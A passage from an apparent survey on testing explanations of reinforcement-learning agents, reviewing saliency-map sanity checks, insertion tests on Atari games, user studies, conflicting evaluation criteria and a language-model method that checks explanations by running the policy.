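Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned from it, and how the agent behaves as a result. They then changed the game itself, using versions of Atari games in which researchers can set every object's position, and checked whether the maps changed as the claim implied.

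The first test used Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball. According to a well-known claim, trained agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. If so, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. This counts against the general claim, but the maps may still have been accurate, because an agent that had learned to use tunnels in only one part of the wall should produce maps like these.

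The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. These interventions reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because the agent died earlier, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same course as in the normal game. Correlations between changes in saliency and changes in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27.

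Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence against using the maps to explain behaviour. However, the fall in reward also confirms that the agent depended on the displayed score, as the maps suggested. The maps did not show how much harm a particular change would do.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. Across 1,000 recorded frames, this was clearly true of one enemy out of five, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. (The table gives −0.298 for another enemy, but its $p$-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of −0.03, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) The researchers then moved the enemies nearer and farther away and found no significant effect, but this test was too imprecise to confirm or refute the claim. For the enemy with the clear correlation, the slope was −0.008 in the recorded frames and −0.011 after the intervention,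 with a standard error that must have been about 0.035.

A claim that passes such a test has correctly predicted the results of one set of changes, but a different claim might have predicted them too. Suppose the doorway robot stops when a second robot is in the doorway and drives when we remove the second robot. The doorway robot may stop for any obstacle, and we would have to put a box in the doorway to find out.

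### Scrambling the network

If we destroy what a network has learned, an explanation of that network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests for image classifiers on this idea:

- *Randomising the weights.* They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards. After each stage, they compared the new map with the original.
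- *Randomising the labels.* They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

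The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several layers, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remained because the formula given earlier multiplies the average slope by $x_i-x_i'$, so an input that equals its baseline scores zero under any network. Most numbers in a warehouse observation are zero. With an all-zero baseline, two unrelated policies would therefore get their non-zero scores in the same few places, and someone looking at a picture of the scores could easily think that the policies worked alike.

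A method can also fail because of the images used in the test. To control for this, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. One network learns to name the shape, another learns to name the digit, and a third has random weights. Like plain gradients, guided backpropagation passes this version of the test, because its maps highlight the object that the network was trained to name. Its failure in the original test therefore doesn't prove that it ignores what a network has learned.

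*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the weight test to four agents, using 1,000 states from each game. It compared LIME, SARFA, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and two methods that cover parts of the screen (occlusion sensitivity and RISE). Most of the maps changed a great deal, but the blurring method's maps depended only weakly on the output layer, where the network computes its action values.

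The researchers changed one part of the method at a time to find the cause of the problem. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions together fixed the problem. This supports the argument behind SARFA that a map should concentrate on the chosen action.

LIME's maps stayed similar on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares edges. The researchers think this is because LIME divides a given screen into the same patches every time, so the edges between patches remain even when the scores change.

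The weight test can detect a method that ignores the network, but a program that used the network's weights to generate random scores would still pass.

### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

Deletion tests remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Huber and colleagues used the reverse procedure, *insertion*, because they considered deletion too similar to the way their methods make saliency maps. They started with a fully obscured screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the total, in order from most to least salient. At each step, they recorded the agent's output for the action it had originally chosen. If the map is right, this output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered.

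The tests obscured the screen with either black or random pixel values. They measured both the Q-value of the chosen action and its *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the general value of the state. The table compares SARFA with maps of random scores, using the area under the curve for the advantage.

| Game | SARFA, black screen | Random map, black screen | SARFA, random pixels | Random map, random pixels |
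|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA's maps scored better than random maps in every game when the test used a black screen, but worse in every game when it used random pixels. This version of SARFA made its maps by covering parts of the screen with black. When the researchers switched it to blurring, its score on random pixels rose to 1.12 in Pac-Man and 0.73 in Frostbite, but its scores on black screens fell to about the level of the random maps. A lack of tuning is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers had already tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find maps that would do well on both kinds of screen.

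The results also depended on which output was being explained. SARFA gave the best results for the advantage, while occlusion sensitivity was better for the Q-value. In the maps the researchers inspected, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, but all the other methods regularly did. The score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but it may not help the agent choose between left and right.

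It is also unclear which version of SARFA they tested. The formula in their appendix sets $K$ to the divergence itself, whereas the original method uses $K=1/(1+D_{KL})$. The appendix version would raise the scores of inputs that change the relative probabilities of the other actions, instead of lowering them. The difference may only be an error in the write-up.

A high score on an insertion test shows that the highlighted pixels are enough to restore the agent's output when the rest of the screen is obscured. Screens are never obscured this way during play, so the agent could be relying on other pixels when it plays.

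### Frozen observations and running episodes

The insertion test uses one frozen observation and measures only what the agent would do next. Another test lets the episode continue and measures the return. The two tests can rank the same explanations differently.

Suppose a robot reaches a crossing. Going left or right takes ten steps, while going straight leads to a jam with a second robot and takes fifteen. The robot observes an arrow on the floor and the second robot ahead. It turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. One explanation attributes the left turn to the arrow, and another to the second robot.

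- Without the arrow, the robot turns left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6.
- Without the second robot in its observation, it turns left with probability 0.7, turns right with probability 0.1 and drives straight on with probability 0.2.

Also suppose that arrows at later crossings guide the robot to its delivery point, and that it would take five extra steps without them. With the discount used earlier, the tests give these results:

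| Test | Effect of hiding the arrow | Effect of hiding the second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen observation: fall in the probability of turning left | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Running episode, input hidden at this crossing only: fall in return | 0 | 0.009 |
| Running episode, input hidden until delivery: fall in return | 0.044 | 0.009 |

The explanation that names the arrow scores higher in the frozen test. When the episode is allowed to continue, the second robot matters more, because the left and right routes are equally good and only driving straight on does harm. Hiding the inputs for the whole trip puts the arrow first again, but this result includes the arrow's effect on later decisions. The frozen test is the right one for a supervisor who wants to know why the robot turned left. To find out which observation prevented a delay, the supervisor needs the test in which the episode continues.

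The experiment with Amidar's score let the episode continue, as did the tests of EMAI and MAGIC-MASK described earlier, which randomised the actions of top-ranked agents or at top-ranked steps. A large fall in reward in such a test shows that interfering with that agent or step harms that particular team. It can't show why the agent chose its original action, because the interference itself may cause part of the harm.

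### Cases with a known answer

Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL, a faster method for estimating Shapley values, by comparing its results with exact values, which can be computed in a small game. Agreement shows that the estimates are accurate, but not that Shapley values are the right quantity to compute. Even exact conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input that the policy never uses.

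Testing whether a method finds the inputs an agent depends on requires an agent whose reasons are known, and the simplest way to get one is to write it by hand. If a robot's program makes it drive exactly when the doorway is empty, any method meant to identify the inputs the robot uses should give the other robot's heading a score of zero. But a method could pass this test on such simple rules and still fail on a trained network, where many inputs interact.

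Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps would reveal a cue they had planted in the input. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each game screen, which encoded the action that a strong expert agent would most probably take, and trained agents to predict the expert's choice. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. Both kinds of agent reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. Their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and those of the agents with useful hints focused on the hint pixels.

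This is better evidence of what the network depends on than a match with exact Shapley values, because the researchers had given the network a shortcut and the maps highlighted it. But the network didn't necessarily use the shortcut, and in some frames the maps highlighted the ball as well. Scrambling the hints after training would show how far the agents relied on them. The test was also easy, because the hints were a few pixels in a fixed place that showed the right action, whereas an ordinary decision may depend on several moving objects.

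One could plant a known cause in a team by giving one robot its teammate's next move as an extra input. Scrambling that input would confirm that the robot uses it, and an explanation of the robot's choices should give the teammate a high score. The labels for failed runs of language-model teams record what experts concluded from reading the logs, rather than causes that were planted.

### Asking people to use the explanations

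Another test is whether people understand the agent better with the explanation. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one with useful hint pixels and one control agent, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who picked the control agent rose from 35.5% without saliency maps to 58.1% with them. Everyone watched the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could come from watching the agents a second time. With the maps, 67.7% also recognised that the other agent mainly used the hint pixels.

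In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) compared saliency maps with *strategy summaries*, which are short clips of the agent playing. The clips showed either random moments or important ones, defined as those where the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than its second-best. Half of the participants saw the clips with saliency maps on top.

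The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One followed the normal scoring, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants first picked the objects that mattered most to each agent and rated how satisfied they were with the videos. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf.

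| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for picking the right objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction after the first task (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random moments | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Guessing would find the better agent half the time. Showing important moments helped with both tasks, but the improvement in choosing the better agent was significant only without saliency maps. The maps had no significant benefit anywhere. When the moments shown were random, the maps may have made it harder to pick the right objects. The study tested only for improvements, and its $p$-value of 0.965 for this comparison corresponds to about 0.07 in a two-sided test.

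People who saw important moments without maps were significantly better at choosing between agents, but they weren't significantly more satisfied after that task.

The saliency maps may have failed to help because people didn't know how to read them. Fewer than a third of the participants' justifications in the first task mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important. The maps themselves may also have been at fault, and a better type might have helped more. Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on the maps and found that they hardly depended on the last layers, so they couldn't distinguish well between the reasons for different actions.

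The answer key is also weak because two of the researchers decided in advance which objects mattered to each agent. They knew how they had trained the agents, but an agent can earn a reward without relying on the objects its designers expect. A high score in the first task therefore means that a participant agreed with the designers.

In the first of two studies of Boggess and colleagues' explanations for teams of decentralised agents, 20 people answered questions about who would do a task, who was most likely to do it, and which task had to come first. They used either the new summary, which combines all agents' tasks in one diagram, or a separate flowchart for each agent. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts. The researchers would have missed most of this benefit if they had collected only ratings, because of the seven ratings,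 including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher with the summary.

In the second study, 21 people predicted what a team of four search-and-rescue robots would do, using explanations that answered "when", "why not" and "what" questions. Accuracy was significantly higher with the new explanations for all three types of question, and so were all seven ratings. Both sets of explanations listed conditions that must hold, but only the new ones listed conditions that *may* be necessary. The researchers think this information explains the improvement.

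Neither study had a group without explanations, and the robots in the second had only four tasks. In larger settings, even a correct answer from the method can be of little use to a supervisor. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained no certain conditions and 153 possible ones, because the robots worked so independently that the order of their tasks varied.

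Correct predictions also don't prove that an explanation identifies the agent's reasons. Someone who learns that the doorway robot always stops when another robot approaches will predict those stops correctly, even if it would have stopped without the other robot there. Satisfaction ratings, such as those in CEMA's user study, are even weaker evidence.

### Reasonable tests can disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders, as the previous section's example of the heavy shelf showed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of them can also disagree with a third criterion, *infidelity*. It measures whether the scores predict the size of the change in output:

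$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of scores, $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the input, and $s$ is the model's output. $\phi^\top I$ is the change in output that the scores predict. Lower infidelity is better.

In the shelf example, the robot waits with probability 0.9. Hiding either the second robot's presence in the doorway or its heading lowers this to 0.5, while hiding the heavy shelf changes nothing. Suppose one explanation gives the heading a score of 1.2 and everything else zero, and another gives the shelf a score of 0.4 and everything else zero. If the test hides one input at a time, the first explanation has an infidelity of 0.27 and the second has 0.16, so the second is better by this measure. The first is better on comprehensiveness because it names an input that matters. Its infidelity is higher because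 it greatly exaggerates that input's effect, which comprehensiveness doesn't take into account.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. The contrast between black screens and random pixels in the Atari benchmark is an example of the first. Two tests can therefore disagree without either one measuring badly.

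Their framework covers tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It doesn't directly cover the return from a running episode, which also depends on the environment and the other agents. Tests of agents therefore involve further choices, such as how long to hide an input and whether to let teammates react.

### Checking each claim by running the policy

Language models can now turn the output of SHAP and similar tools into fluent explanations, which makes it easier to present a wrong explanation convincingly. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, propose a method, FAX, that treats such an explanation as a draft and checks it before anyone reads it:

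1. A language model splits the draft into separate claims, such as "the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron".
2. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests whose results the claim predicts. If iron is the reason, removing iron from the agent's observation should change the action.
3. It runs the trained policy on the altered observation and marks the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
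4. The final explanation keeps corroborated claims, drops or rewrites refuted ones, and omits inconclusive claims or presents them as uncertain.

The researchers also built a benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which scores explanations by a similar procedure. It has 41 scenarios from Crafter, an open-world survival game, with three agents that prefer finding diamonds, collecting items or avoiding fights. A language model derives five predictions from each explanation, each about how the agent would act after a particular change to the situation. The benchmark checks these predictions by running the agent's policy, and the score is the share that come true.

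| Method | Predictions that came true | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without a structured procedure | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Structured procedure without checks | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Model reflects on its own draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Asking the model to reconsider its draft hardly helped, so the improvement seems to come from running the policy. Fluency was no guide to correctness, since the explanations with the lowest score for correct predictions were among the most fluent. Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on three standard tabular data sets, where it was only competitive with earlier systems. They argue that a language model can do well on such data by predicting the correct label itself, without learning anything about the model it is supposed to explain.

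The score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. The predictions depend on the explanation, so an explanation with a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX also has an advantage in this benchmark because both check claims by editing the agent's situation. The Atari experiments showed how much such a match between method and test can matter.

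FAX can also reject a true claim when the agent has two sufficient reasons. Suppose a robot waits if the doorway is blocked or its shelf is heavy, and both are true. Removing either one alone leaves the decision unchanged, so separate tests would refute both claims. Removing both at once would reveal the dependence, but only if the language model proposes that test. The benchmark also checks only the agent's next action after each change, so it can't confirm claims about the agent's longer-term plans.
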